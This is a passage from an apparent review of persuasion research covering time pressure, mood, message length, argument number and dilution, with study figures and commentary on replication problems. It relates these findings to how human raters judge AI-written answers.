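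The results for style are harder for the older models to explain. According to those models, cues should matter relatively more when people can't scrutinize, yet the fluent speaker's advantage was no larger among hurried students (about .6) than among the others (about 1.0). Style still affected readers who had five minutes. They listed an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments when the speaker was fluent, but only 1.4 when he was hesitant, and they thought more about him. Sparks and Areni had expected style to affect both groups, since hesitations are part of the argument's wording and readers can't ignore them as easily as a photograph next to the text.

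Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, limited readers' exposure to a description of a new product and found the pattern that both models predict. Readers who understood little of the description relied on whether the inventor was an expert or a novice, while those who understood more did not. Because the experiment varied the source and not the quality of the arguments, it shows greater reliance on a cue but can't show less scrutiny in the usual way, through a weaker effect of argument quality. Kao, in *Message sidedness in advertising*, studied 336 undergraduates at three levels of time pressure, but varied whether the advertisement presented one side or two, not the quality of its arguments.

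Time limits may also affect motivation, not only ability. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) gave people judgment tasks with or without time pressure. Hurried people relied more on the information they received first, on ethnic stereotypes when grading an essay, and on an arbitrary starting number when making an estimate. These effects were weaker when people expected others to evaluate their judgments. Kruglanski's interpretation was that a deadline makes people want to settle on an answer, so they "freeze" on an early one and stop considering alternatives. This work led to the theory of need for closure, the desire for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. If he is right, a rater with a strict time limit may stop thinking before the time is up.

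Persuasion experiments seldom measure accuracy, but more recent experiments have tested whether haste reduces it. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had 1,635 online participants judge the accuracy of real and false news headlines. Some first answered within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again with no time limit or memory task. Given the chance to think, they believed false headlines less, whether or not the headlines suited their politics, but their belief in true headlines did not change.

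Sultan and colleagues (2022) also found that time pressure made people worse at telling true news from false, but it didn't change how inclined they were overall to call headlines true.

Time pressure doesn't make people rely more on every mental shortcut, however. People tend to believe statements more if they have seen them before, perhaps because familiar statements are easier to read. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) used the heuristic-systematic model to predict that time pressure would make this effect larger, but it didn't in their three experiments.

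These findings are compatible, because a deadline may leave people less time to use what they know without making them rely more on any particular cue. Roughly the same thing happened with the Scann-X. But headlines and single statements contain no chain of reasoning to examine, so they are an imperfect guide to how people judge a long explanation in a hurry. Experiments that combine long arguments, limited reading time and a measure of accuracy would be more informative, but persuasion researchers have done few of them.

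### Text that is hard to follow

A reader with plenty of time can still be unable to scrutinize a text she doesn't understand. In their second study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken changed how well people understood the product description by varying their relevant background knowledge instead of their reading time. As in the first study, the inventor's expertise affected only people who understood little.

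Hafer, Reynolds and Obertynski (1996) used recorded speeches on a legal issue that made the same arguments in either plain or complicated language. Complicated language reduced the effect of argument quality on persuasion and increased the effect of the speaker's status. In a separate experiment with 120 participants, strong arguments had less of an advantage over weak ones when the arguments were difficult to understand.

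In a master's thesis, *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople*, Obertynski (1996) played a speech to 167 undergraduates and varied the complexity of its language, the strength of its arguments and the speaker's status. The strong and weak versions didn't differ as intended, so she could not use the standard measure of scrutiny. Attitudes correlated with both favorable and unfavorable thoughts when the speech was easy, but only with favorable thoughts when it was difficult. This suggests, though only indirectly, that listeners had trouble turning their objections to a difficult speech into a lower opinion of its position.

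In the thesis, men were also more favorable to the speaker's position than women and recalled the arguments better. A controversial local plea bargain at the time may have contributed to this difference. Obertynski concluded that models centered on thinking might not apply well to issues that people feel strongly about.

Difficult text doesn't always make an expert more persuasive, because readers can blame the writer for their confusion. In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people attributed the difficulty to the source and thought less of messages they couldn't understand. Difficulty can therefore count against a message before the reader considers who wrote it. Readers have more reason to defer to an expert when they assume the subject itself is hard.

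### Does more time or a second reading help?

If an obstacle keeps people from scrutinizing arguments, removing it should restore their judgment. Albarracin and Wyer tested this by repeating their distraction experiment with 164 new students and ten minutes of reading time instead of five. They reported that the extra time eliminated the effect of distraction on the impact of argument strength, and the interaction between distraction and argument strength did disappear (F = .01). The table shows how much more favorable students' attitudes were after strong arguments than after weak ones in the two experiments.

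| Background while reading | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet noise only | 2.61 | 1.05 |
| Loud conversation | .62 | 1.10 |

The distracted students responded somewhat more to argument strength with ten minutes than with five. But the two rows match mainly because the undistracted students responded much less with more time, when they relied more on what they already believed about exams and less on the newsletter. In a pretest, the most common thoughts about comprehensive exams had all been objections, such as the extra work. Longer reading can thus weaken a message's influence, even when its arguments are good, because people bring in considerations the author left out.

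Mood still influenced the distracted students, by 1.16 points compared with 1.79 in the earlier experiment. In both experiments they were told to read the newsletter only once, so the extra minutes gave them time to think but not to reread. The two experiments also used different groups of students at different times, so the comparison between five and ten minutes is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

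Repeating a message gives people another chance to consider arguments they missed. Cacioppo and Petty (1989) played students a strong or weak message either once or three times and found that repetition made the strong arguments more persuasive and the weak ones less so, as we would expect if it led to more scrutiny. But in their 1979 experiments, agreement rose from one hearing to three and then fell by the fifth, as listeners grew tired of the message and began to object to it.

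Maheswaran, Sternthal and Gurhan (1996), in *Acquisition and impact of consumer expertise*, found that repeating and organizing product information helped novices learn it and made them like the product more. Neither had much effect on what experts learned. The novices' higher ratings are a reason for caution, because people can learn a sales message better without getting better at judging it.

A break from the material is a less promising remedy. Handley and Runnion (2011), in *Evidence that unconscious thinking influences persuasion based on argument quality*, proposed that people can keep weighing rapidly presented arguments unconsciously while distracted. A large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no support for the broader claim that distraction improves complex decisions. The second answers in the headline experiment are more encouraging, because those participants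 had more time, had nothing else to remember and could look at the headline again. They also knew enough about the news to use the time, and extra time would not give the juror listening to the accountants the knowledge needed to follow them.

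## Good mood and reduced scrutiny

Mood also affects how closely people attend to a message, but psychologists disagree about whether it changes their motivation or their ability to do so. Studies typically find that happy people find strong and weak arguments about equally convincing, while people in a neutral or mildly sad mood find the strong ones more convincing.

In 1988, the psychologist Gerd Bohner tested whether good mood reduces scrutiny outside the laboratory, with 52 callers at a public telephone in a German city. Half of them found a one-mark coin in the booth, which pretests had shown to improve people's mood. Before they could dial, a woman working with Bohner asked to go first. She either explained that her boss would be in his office for only five more minutes or gave no good reason. Callers who hadn't found a coin let her go first 92 percent of the time when she had a good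 reason and 39 percent when she didn't, compared with 75 and 50 percent for those who had found one. The effect of a good reason was statistically significant only among callers without a coin, but it was not significantly larger than the effect among those who had found one.

### The student-fee experiments

*Mood and persuasion* (Schwarz, Bless and Bohner, 1990), a review of this research, describes the telephone study and two better-controlled experiments from *Mood and Persuasion: A Cognitive Response Analysis* (Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack, 1990). In the first experiment, 87 women at a German university spent 15 minutes writing a vivid account of a pleasant or an unpleasant event in their lives, supposedly to help develop a questionnaire. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, they heard a recording that gave either strong or weak arguments for higher student services fees.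 The researchers told some students that the study was about language comprehension and others that it was about evaluating arguments. A control group gave opinions on the fees without writing about an event or hearing the recording.

Among students who thought the study was about language, those who had recalled an unpleasant event approved of the increase more after strong arguments than after weak ones (5.4 against 3.0 on a nine-point scale). Those who had recalled a pleasant event gave almost the same rating either way (4.6 and 4.7). The control group averaged 3.3, so even the weak arguments had persuaded the happy students somewhat.

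The thoughts the students listed fit this result. After an unpleasant memory, 31 percent of thoughts were favorable when the arguments were strong and 6 percent when they were weak. After a pleasant memory, the shares were 14 and 16 percent. But when the researchers asked students directly how good the arguments were, both groups rated the strong ones at about 6.0 and the weak ones at 3.5. The happy students noticed the difference but did not use it to form an opinion, much like the distracted newsletter readers in Albarracin and Wyer's experiments.

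The second experiment, with 75 women, used the same materials and gave half the students arithmetic problems to solve while they listened. The problems removed the advantage of strong arguments among students in a bad mood but made no difference among happy students. This suggests that the happy students were already thinking little about the arguments, so the problems had little thinking to disrupt.

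The labels "good mood" and "bad mood" exaggerate the contrast. Students in the first experiment rated how they felt from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), and the average was 7.0 after a pleasant memory and 6.1 after an unpleasant one. Even the second group's average was above the scale's midpoint. No group heard the message in an unaltered mood, so these experiments can't show whether happiness reduces scrutiny or sadness increases it. Their averages are also imprecise, because each condition had only about ten students.

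### Three explanations

Schwarz and his colleagues explain the effect with feelings-as-information, the idea that people treat their feelings as evidence about their situation. People in a bad mood take it as a sign that something is wrong, so they attend to details and try to avoid mistakes. People in a good mood assume that all is well and see no need for the effort unless another goal requires it. On this account, a good mood reduces people's motivation to scrutinize a message but not their ability to do so.

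Diane Mackie and Leila Worth proposed instead that a good mood leaves people with less capacity to think about a message. People may have more pleasant memories than unpleasant ones, and the pleasant ones may be more closely connected. If so, a good mood brings many of them to mind, and they draw attention away from the message.

According to Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's hedonic contingency view, how closely people read something depends partly on how they expect it to affect their mood. Almost anything a sad person does is likely to make her feel better, so she has little reason to be choosy. Most activities would make a happy person feel worse, so she learns to pick the ones that will keep her happy. She might read a plan for a street festival closely and skim a report on closing the local hospital.

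These accounts make different predictions about what would make happy people think harder:

| Account | Why happy people often think less | What should make them think harder |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings-as-information | Their mood suggests that effort is unnecessary | Another reason to make the effort, even without extra time |
| Capacity | Pleasant thoughts take up their attention | More time, but not a request to try harder |
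| Hedonic contingency | The message might spoil their mood | A message that is pleasant to think about |

### More time or a better reason

Mackie and Worth (1989) tested the capacity account by having people in a good or neutral mood read a strong or weak message. Some had only enough time to read it once, while others had as long as they liked. With limited time, neutral readers distinguished strong from weak arguments and happy readers did not. With unlimited time, happy readers spent longer on the message than neutral readers and distinguished the arguments just as well. This pattern held for two topics and two ways of improving people's mood. Mackie and Worth argued that unmotivated readers wouldn't have used the extra time, so the happy readers must have lacked capacity. Because they compared happy readers with neutral ones, their results also show that a good mood can reduce scrutiny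 below its ordinary level.

Schwarz and colleagues offer another interpretation. Telling people to take as long as they like may increase their motivation by suggesting that the experimenter wants a carefully considered response. In the fee experiment, the students asked to evaluate the arguments had no extra listening time because the recording ran at a fixed speed. The table shows the fees students recommended, in German marks. The control group recommended 48.44.

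| Mood and arguments | Study described as being about language | Study described as being about evaluating arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood, strong arguments | 51.11 | 53.98 |
| Good mood, weak arguments | 56.43 | 47.78 |
| Bad mood, strong arguments | 54.00 | 59.29 |
| Bad mood, weak arguments | 48.75 | 45.63 |

Happy students who thought the study was about language recommended a somewhat higher fee after the weak arguments. When the researchers asked them to evaluate the arguments, they recommended a higher fee only after the strong ones, so they must have had enough capacity to tell the difference. But mood may still have had some effect, because the gap between the fees recommended after strong and weak arguments was about 6 marks for happy students and about 14 for the others. Schwarz and colleagues also concede that students asked to evaluate the arguments may have spent longer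 thinking before they answered.

They conclude that any loss of capacity is unlikely to be severe, and later evidence supports this. In an experiment by Isen, Rosenzweig and Young (1991), medical students read descriptions of six patients and decided which one most probably had lung cancer. Those in a good mood decided sooner than the others and tended to go on to suggest diagnoses and treatments for the remaining patients. *Affective Ingredients*, a handbook chapter on emotion and thinking, describes the capacity account as out of favor and adds that positive feelings may even increase capacity.

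### Messages that are pleasant to think about

The fee experiments can't separate the feelings-as-information view from the hedonic contingency view. Students don't want to pay higher fees, so a happy student may have avoided thinking about the recording either because she felt no need to or because she expected it to spoil her mood.

Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*, tested competing explanations of how mood affects scrutiny by varying how pleasant the message was. In their first experiment, happy people scrutinized a message more than people in a neutral mood did, as long as it didn't threaten their mood. In the second, happy people scrutinized an uplifting message more than sad people did, and a depressing one less. The other accounts, that happy people have less mental capacity or see effort as unnecessary, predict less scrutiny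 of uplifting messages as well.

In the second experiment, the uplifting message took a position its readers already favored, while the depressing one took a position they opposed, as Handley and Lassiter (2002) point out in *Mood and Information Processing*. Happy people may therefore have been avoiding disagreement rather than gloom. Either could spoil a good mood, so the result still fits the hedonic contingency view, but it doesn't show which one people were avoiding.

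Handley and Lassiter also tested the claim that sad people aren't choosy. In their second study, both happy and sad people scrutinized an uplifting message more than a depressing one, though sad people did so only when they had no prior expectation about how the message would make them feel. This fits the older negative state relief model, in which sad people look for things that will cheer them up.

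The strict version of the hedonic contingency view, in which happy people are mainly concerned with staying happy, doesn't hold up either. Happy people think carefully about unpleasant information when it is important or concerns them personally, or when someone asks them to. The psychologist Lisa Aspinwall therefore proposed in 1998 that they avoid such information unless it serves another of their goals. This revision makes the view more plausible but harder to distinguish from feelings-as-information, which also allows other goals to override a good mood.

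### Happy people and cues

If happy people think less about arguments, both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model predict that cues will influence them relatively more. There is little evidence for this prediction. When Mackie and Worth varied the speaker's expertise, expertise influenced happy people slightly more than people in a neutral mood, but the difference was only marginally significant. According to *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, a later paper on mood and source credibility, persuasion research lacks evidence that people use heuristics more in a good mood than in a bad one.

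A donation study by Bohner and others found the opposite of what we would expect if people in a good mood relied more on surface cues. Sixty-four people received good or bad results on a fake aptitude test, and a woman then asked them to give money to a group that supported disabled students. She showed them a list of either 2 or 19 previous donors. The longer list made people in a bad mood more likely to give and had no significant effect on people in a good mood. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood looked for additional information because the request contained only one argument. But between 75 and 100 percent of people in a good mood gave in every condition, so a longer list could hardly have raised that rate.

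The timing of a good mood also matters. In an experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, Bless and Schwarz changed some students' mood before they heard the fee recording and others' afterward, just before asking for their opinion. When the mood came first, happy students again responded about equally to strong and weak arguments. Their approval differed by .2 points on the nine-point scale, compared with 2.2 for students in a bad mood. When the mood came after the recording, happy students responded more to argument quality than students in a bad mood did, with a gap of 3.6 points compared with 1.5.

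Schwarz and colleagues suggest that a happy person skips the details while listening to a message and later relies on a general impression when giving an opinion about it, such as "those were pretty good arguments," while a sadder person also recalls the less convincing points. A follow-up experiment supports this. Some participants first rated the overall quality of the arguments, and others counted them. Then a comedy clip put some people in a good mood, and a report on children with cancer put others in a bad one. Among participants who had rated the arguments, the happy ones distinguished strong from weak arguments more than the sad ones did. Happy participants who had only counted the arguments did not distinguish them at all.

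### The weather study and its replications

Feelings-as-information became well known through an experiment on life satisfaction rather than persuasion. In the second study of *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983), a caller telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but not if the caller had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge their lives partly by their current mood unless they have another explanation for it.

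Much larger studies haven't found that weather affects life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues analyzed about 90,000 observations from an Australian survey and found an effect close to zero, as Simonsohn (2015) discusses in *Rain & Happiness*. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. Unusually sunny or cloudy days made no difference either, which weakens the argument that the 1983 study found an effect because its weather was especially striking.

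The original effect was also implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn notes that people who married in the past year differ from those who were widowed by only about 1.5 points. Weather hardly affects mood, according to studies reviewed in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015), one of which followed 1,233 Germans. In a retrospective, Schwarz and Clore (2003) remembered no disappointing pretests or failed attempts, and wondered whether they had forgotten them or had been "just plain lucky."

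Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about people misjudging the source of their mood and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair point, because a survey that relies on weather can't show what mood does if weather doesn't change people's mood. Simonsohn agrees that the survey results don't refute feelings-as-information. But Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, cites a major 2017 replication attempt by Yap and colleagues that failed to reproduce the 1983 study's key finding.

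These failures bear only indirectly on scrutiny, because they concern how people judge their lives, and Bless and colleagues changed people's mood with memories, not weather. But they weaken the case for the explanation Schwarz and colleagues prefer. They are also a reason to be careful with other small experiments from the same period, including those on mood and argument quality. Schwarz and colleagues called that effect "robust and reliably replicable," but only one of the papers they cited came from outside their own group and Mackie's.

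We can be moderately confident that a good mood makes people less likely to scrutinize an unwelcome message when nobody has asked them to judge it. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that happy people are careless, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Raters of AI answers are asked to judge what they read, as were the students told to evaluate the fee arguments, so the raters' mood probably matters less than their time or knowledge.

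## Number of arguments and length of message

Writers can easily make a message longer. Readers notice the length before they take in any of the claims, so it can sway them even if they evaluate nothing. They may be relying on the rule "length implies strength," which Wood and colleagues suggest people learn from experience. For example, a surveyor who finds serious damp in a house will fill several pages with readings and photographs, while one who is guessing may write a paragraph. After seeing enough such reports, a buyer may assume that a long report is a good one and accept its conclusion without checking the readings.

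Judging the strength of a message by its length works reasonably well when writing more takes more evidence or effort. It fails when the extra text is padding, and it is a poor guide to text from an AI model, which can produce another page with almost no extra effort.

Experiments on length often mix three things. Suppose a transport planner argues for a new bus route because it would make the hospital easier to reach. She can lengthen her case in different ways:

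- She can add arguments, for instance that the route would also serve a new school and take cars off the main road.
- She can add words, by making the point about the hospital again in different terms.
- She can add information, by reporting that the trip now takes 50 minutes and that 4,000 patients make it every month.

Someone who skims a message can see how long it is and can often count its arguments, but has to read them to learn how much information they contain. Adding arguments usually adds words and information too, so an experiment that compares six arguments with two can't show whether the number of arguments, the length or the information made the difference.

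Psychologists have offered two explanations for why more arguments are more persuasive. Extra arguments may give people more to consider, an idea that goes back to a 1974 study of mock jurors by Calder, Insko and Yandell. They may also bring to mind a simple rule that more arguments are better. *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (2025), a study of companies' promotional messages, includes both explanations.

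### Three arguments or nine

Chaiken's 1980 experiment could not separate these explanations, because involved students who merely counted the arguments would also have agreed more with six than with two.

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, varied both the number and the quality of arguments to tell whether people were evaluating the arguments or just counting them. People who count should find nine weak arguments more convincing than three, while people who evaluate them should find nine less convincing because each additional weak argument gives them something else to object to.

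In one of their two experiments, students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, on an issue that was either relevant to them or not. The table shows the effect of reading nine arguments instead of three.

| Arguments | Low relevance | High relevance |
|---|---|---|
| All strong | More agreement | More agreement |
| All weak | More agreement | Less agreement |

Overall, the number of arguments mattered more to the uninvolved students, and argument quality mattered more to the involved ones. If the involved students had only been counting, nine weak arguments would have persuaded them more than three. Counting therefore probably does not explain Chaiken's result with involved students, provided that her six arguments were reasonably good. But the uninvolved students responded to number as if it were a cue, so the objection to treating it as pure content was fair.

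Petty describes the other experiment in lecture slides titled *The elaboration likelihood model*. Students read a case for raising tuition, either at their own university or at a distant but comparable one. The case contained three strong arguments, three weak arguments, or all six. Students with nothing at stake agreed more with all six arguments than with the three strong or the three weak ones alone. Students whose own tuition might rise agreed no more with all six than with the three strong ones alone.

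Petty concludes that the uninvolved students counted the arguments and inferred that "More is Better." They could also have noticed that there was more text, since six arguments usually take up more space than three. The result is the same for a persuader, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the effect, because limiting the number of arguments would not change how readers respond to length.

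A later study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, also compared nine arguments with three. The researchers made some students highly involved by letting them vote on their final examination questions, and a check confirmed that these students felt more involved. Yet neither the number of arguments nor its combination with involvement had a significant effect on any measure.

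The arguments were of moderate quality, which may explain why the involved students showed no preference. It doesn't explain the result for the uninvolved students, who should still have relied on the number of arguments. The researchers suggested that mentioning the final examination had made everyone diligent. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the data, and nothing else they measured supports it.

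### The same arguments at twice the length

Wood and colleagues held the number of arguments at three and varied the number of words. Some of their readers did not know enough to evaluate the arguments, whereas Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students lacked a reason to do so.

Wood and colleagues ran the experiment in two sessions at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and analyzed the results of 120 psychology students. In the first session, the students gave their opinions on seven social issues, including preservation of the environment. They then had two minutes to list facts they believed about preservation and another two to list occasions when they had done something related to it. The researchers added up the items on both lists and classed the 39 students with fewer than four items as low in knowledge, the 40 with more than six as high, and the other 41 as medium.

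One or two weeks later, the students read a transcript of an interview with a biology graduate student who was "not very strongly in favor of preservation." Almost all of them already disagreed with him. Their average opinion in the first session was 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very favorable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavorable).

The graduate student's arguments were either strong or weak. In the strong version, he said that environmental rules slow growth and cost jobs, that a growing world population will need the land for farming, and that the country should use its own coal and shale oil. He cited facts from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. One argument in the weak version was that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to enjoy the environment, and his sources included people such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

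Each argument came in a long form of about 160 words or a short form of about 75. The long form gave more detail but made essentially the same points, and pretest readers found the two forms about equally strong and easy to follow. The design therefore varied length independently of the number of arguments, and almost independently of the amount of information.

The table shows the students' opinions after reading, adjusted for what they had thought beforehand. Higher numbers mean that the interview persuaded them more.

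| Knowledge of the issue | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among low-knowledge readers, the long interviews moved opinion about 1.5 points further than the short ones (F = 6.73). These readers agreed somewhat more with the weak arguments than with the strong ones, though not significantly. Among high-knowledge readers, strong arguments moved opinion about 1.1 points further than weak ones (F = 3.94, just above the conventional threshold), while length made a difference of only about .1. Medium-knowledge readers resembled the high-knowledge group, but neither argument quality nor length affected them significantly. Even the most persuaded group, at 5.86, was still on the preservation side of the scale's midpoint.

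These results suggest that length persuades uninformed readers and quality persuades informed ones, but they have the same weakness as Chaiken's first experiment, because the interaction between length and knowledge was not significant (F = 1.84, p < .17). Wood and colleagues also tested whether the effect of length declined steadily as knowledge rose, but the result was not significant at the 5 percent level (F = 2.85). The matching test for quality was significant (F = 5.63). The evidence that knowledgeable readers respond more to quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that they respond less to length. Each of the twelve conditions had only 8 to 14 students, which may be too few to detect the length interaction even if it is real.

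The researchers also didn't assign students to know more or less. In pretesting, people who could list more about preservation also said the issue involved them more (a correlation of .51), so the high-knowledge group may have cared more. Wood and colleagues checked whether the lists reflected a general trait, such as a habit of thinking hard, by testing whether how much students could list about psychological research predicted how much they changed their opinions on preservation. It didn't, which makes a general trait less likely but doesn't rule out concern for the environment in particular. The lists also measured how much students had to say, whether or not it was true.

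High-knowledge readers also changed their opinions less than the others did (F = 9.37 for the steady trend across the three groups). Wood and colleagues took this to mean that people with their own facts and experiences rely on those more than on the message. Their interpretation fits the Purdue dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, in which relevance made people more responsive to argument quality only if they knew little.

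### Why length worked on uninformed readers

The students rated the graduate student as more expert when his answers were long (F = 3.79, p = .05). On a 15-point scale, longer answers raised his apparent expertise by about 2.2 points among high-knowledge readers, by about .5 among medium-knowledge readers and not at all among low-knowledge readers, who were the ones length persuaded. The difference between the groups was not significant. If it is real, low-knowledge readers took length directly as a sign of a good case, without first concluding that the speaker was an expert.

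Wood and colleagues attribute the high-knowledge readers' responses to what Chaiken later called attenuation. These readers gave the speaker credit for a long answer, but their assessment of his arguments outweighed it.

Low-knowledge readers noticed the quality of the arguments. They rated the strong ones at about 10.5 for validity and the weak ones at about 6.4, nearly the same gap as in the other groups. Noticing that a speaker cites the *Wall Street Journal* takes no knowledge of environmental policy. But like the happy students who heard the case for higher fees, these readers didn't use the difference in forming their opinions. Wood and colleagues suggest that uninformed readers had less confidence in their judgments of argument quality than in the rule about length.

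The thoughts the students listed are consistent with this account. Low-knowledge readers wrote more comments on the interview as a whole, such as "He talked a lot." High-knowledge readers wrote more about particular arguments, for example that they didn't believe the claims about unemployment.

### When extra arguments weaken a case

A reader who evaluates every argument still has to combine them into one opinion. If she adds them up, any argument with some merit will help, but if she averages them, a weak argument will reduce the effect of a strong one. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It also made people's predictions of a student's grades more moderate when they were given irrelevant personal details along with the relevant information. In TED's *How to make your arguments stronger*, the researcher Niro Sivanathan calls averaging the most robust psychological explanation for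 the effect. He gives the example of drug advertising, where listing minor side effects can make the serious ones seem less alarming.

Both the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model predict that adding weak arguments to strong ones makes a message less persuasive to involved readers, because these readers should notice which arguments are weak. In one experiment, researchers varied involvement and the number of strong and weak arguments for the senior exam. The weak arguments reduced attitude change, and the thoughts participants listed suggested that they had combined their good and bad reactions into one judgment.

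*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four online experiments on dilution, with 118 to 172 participants each. Participants read a short German text in favor of a project. The text gave either one strong argument alone or the same argument after three or four others. Participants then rated the project on five scales, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5. The table's strength ratings for the added arguments come from the participants in the first two experiments and from separate pretests in the other two.

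| Project | Rated strength of added arguments (1–5) | Attitude, strong argument alone | Attitude, with added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.1–3.3 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Moving a railway line | 2.5–3.2 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.1–2.4 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Full-body health check, weak additions | 1.5–1.8 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Full-body health check, moderate additions | 3.2–3.5 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

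The extra arguments helped when people thought them moderately strong and hurt when people thought them weak. Obermaier and Koch had meant the additions in the cultural center experiment to be weak, so they hadn't expected them to help. They explained the unexpected result afterwards by how strong the participants found the additions, then tested that explanation with the swimming pool and the health check. Both results supported it. The effects are not large, though, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The swimming pool result (p = .02) would be about .04 on the more usual two-tailed test.

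Averaging can explain why moderate arguments helped, even though they were weaker than the strong one, if readers also average in the opinion they started with. Without that opinion, adding moderate arguments would lower the average. For example, if a reader's opinion of a project starts at 2 out of 10 and she reads one argument worth 9, her average is 5.5. Three more arguments worth 7 each raise it to 6.4, because 7 is above 5.5, while three worth 3 each lower it to 4. These numbers are invented, and Obermaier and Koch didn't examine how their participants combined the arguments.

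Their findings are hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment. They deliberately chose topics with little relevance to the participants, and uninvolved students had agreed more when Petty and Cacioppo added three weak arguments to three strong ones. One possible reason is that each added argument was only a sentence long. It takes little effort to see that scratched tiles are a poor reason to renovate a swimming pool, and the unimodel predicts that even hurried readers will use arguments that simple. Four sentences also hardly make a text look long, so readers may not have thought of the rule that length implies strength.

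Other tests of dilution have produced conflicting results. Health campaigns often list ten reasons to quit smoking, which may include better-smelling clothes alongside a lower risk of lung cancer. *“Top 10” reasons* found that adding mildly favorable reasons made such a message less persuasive than one with fewer reasons, all of them strong. Obermaier and Koch, by contrast, found that moderate arguments helped. The preprint *When Less is More* describes two studies of legal reasoning and AI regulation. The first suggested dilution, but the second failed to replicate it.

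Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments on correcting dubious claims, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*. They found that four to six counterarguments worked as well as two. An extra weak argument can evidently hurt a case, but it doesn't do so reliably, and nobody has yet worked out exactly when it does.

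Giving many reasons may also make people suspect a motive. Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management predicted that giving more arguments than is usual in a setting would make the author look biased. If Yelp reviewers normally give three reasons for liking a restaurant, for example, one who gives ten may seem to have a motive. Their three experiments, which included restaurant reviews and brand endorsements, supported the prediction. *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, in the newsletter presenternotes, describes research in which extra arguments made the sender look more expert but also more like someone with something to sell. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so nine arguments persuaded people about as well as one. This is a secondhand account, but the gain in apparent expertise matches what Wood and colleagues found with longer answers.

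### What length does at each level of scrutiny

In the elaboration likelihood model, what length does to people depends on how much they are already thinking, as with a confident voice. When people scrutinize a message little, length can play these roles:

- It can be a cue to the strength of the case, as it apparently was for the uninvolved students in 1984 and for Wood's low-knowledge readers.
- It can discourage them from reading on. They then have to go by whatever they have picked up, which for the students given 20 seconds with the Scann-X transcript was mostly the first two arguments.

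When people scrutinize a message closely, the extra material itself matters more:

- Further strong arguments add evidence and increase agreement.
- Further weak ones give readers more to object to and may dilute the strong ones.
- A long answer can make its author seem more expert, which could lead readers to interpret vague passages generously. An unusually long list of reasons can make the author seem biased instead.

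Experimenters have paid much less attention to people who give a message moderate thought, though they are probably the most common readers of long texts. Petty's slides describe them as evaluating the first few arguments, or all of them but not very carefully. For such readers, the opening of a long message could persuade through its arguments, while the unread remainder served as a cue. A writer could therefore gain by putting the best point first and then padding the text.

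Obermaier and Koch can't test this because they always put the weak arguments before the strong one. That order may have made the strong argument look better by contrast, as they point out, but anyone who stopped reading early would have seen only the weak ones. A better test would vary the order of the arguments, the amount of padding and the time available to read them.

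## Careful thinking that favors one side

People can think hard about a message and still have thoughts that mostly favor one side, as parents may when judging whether their own child is a delinquent. Petty and Cacioppo call this biased elaboration, and it can have more than one cause.

### Why careful readers dismiss evidence

Suppose a town is considering speed cameras, and a new study concludes that cameras don't prevent accidents. Three residents read it carefully and, for different reasons, reach opposite conclusions or don't change their minds.

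- **A motive.** The owner of a delivery company expects his drivers to collect fines. He welcomes the study and doesn't look for faults in it, although he would have examined a favorable one line by line.
- **One-sided knowledge.** A retired teacher has no stake in the decision, but for years she has read only a road-safety newsletter that supports cameras. She wants to be fair, yet she can think of ten objections to the study and nothing in its favor. Petty and Cacioppo call this an ability bias.
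- **Strong prior evidence.** A traffic engineer has read twenty good studies from both sides, and most found that cameras work. One contrary result changes her mind only a little. She isn't biased, because the evidence she already has justifies giving the new study limited weight.

Petty and Cacioppo suspect that purely objective or purely biased thinking is rare, because people often have competing motives and know somewhat more about one side. Memory can also bias later thinking. People who remember mainly their own side's arguments and the other side's weakest ones will reach a one-sided conclusion even when they try to be fair.

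These cases call for different responses. Removing the stake might help the company owner, and supplying the missing information might help the teacher, but the engineer needs no correction.

### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favor and half opposed.

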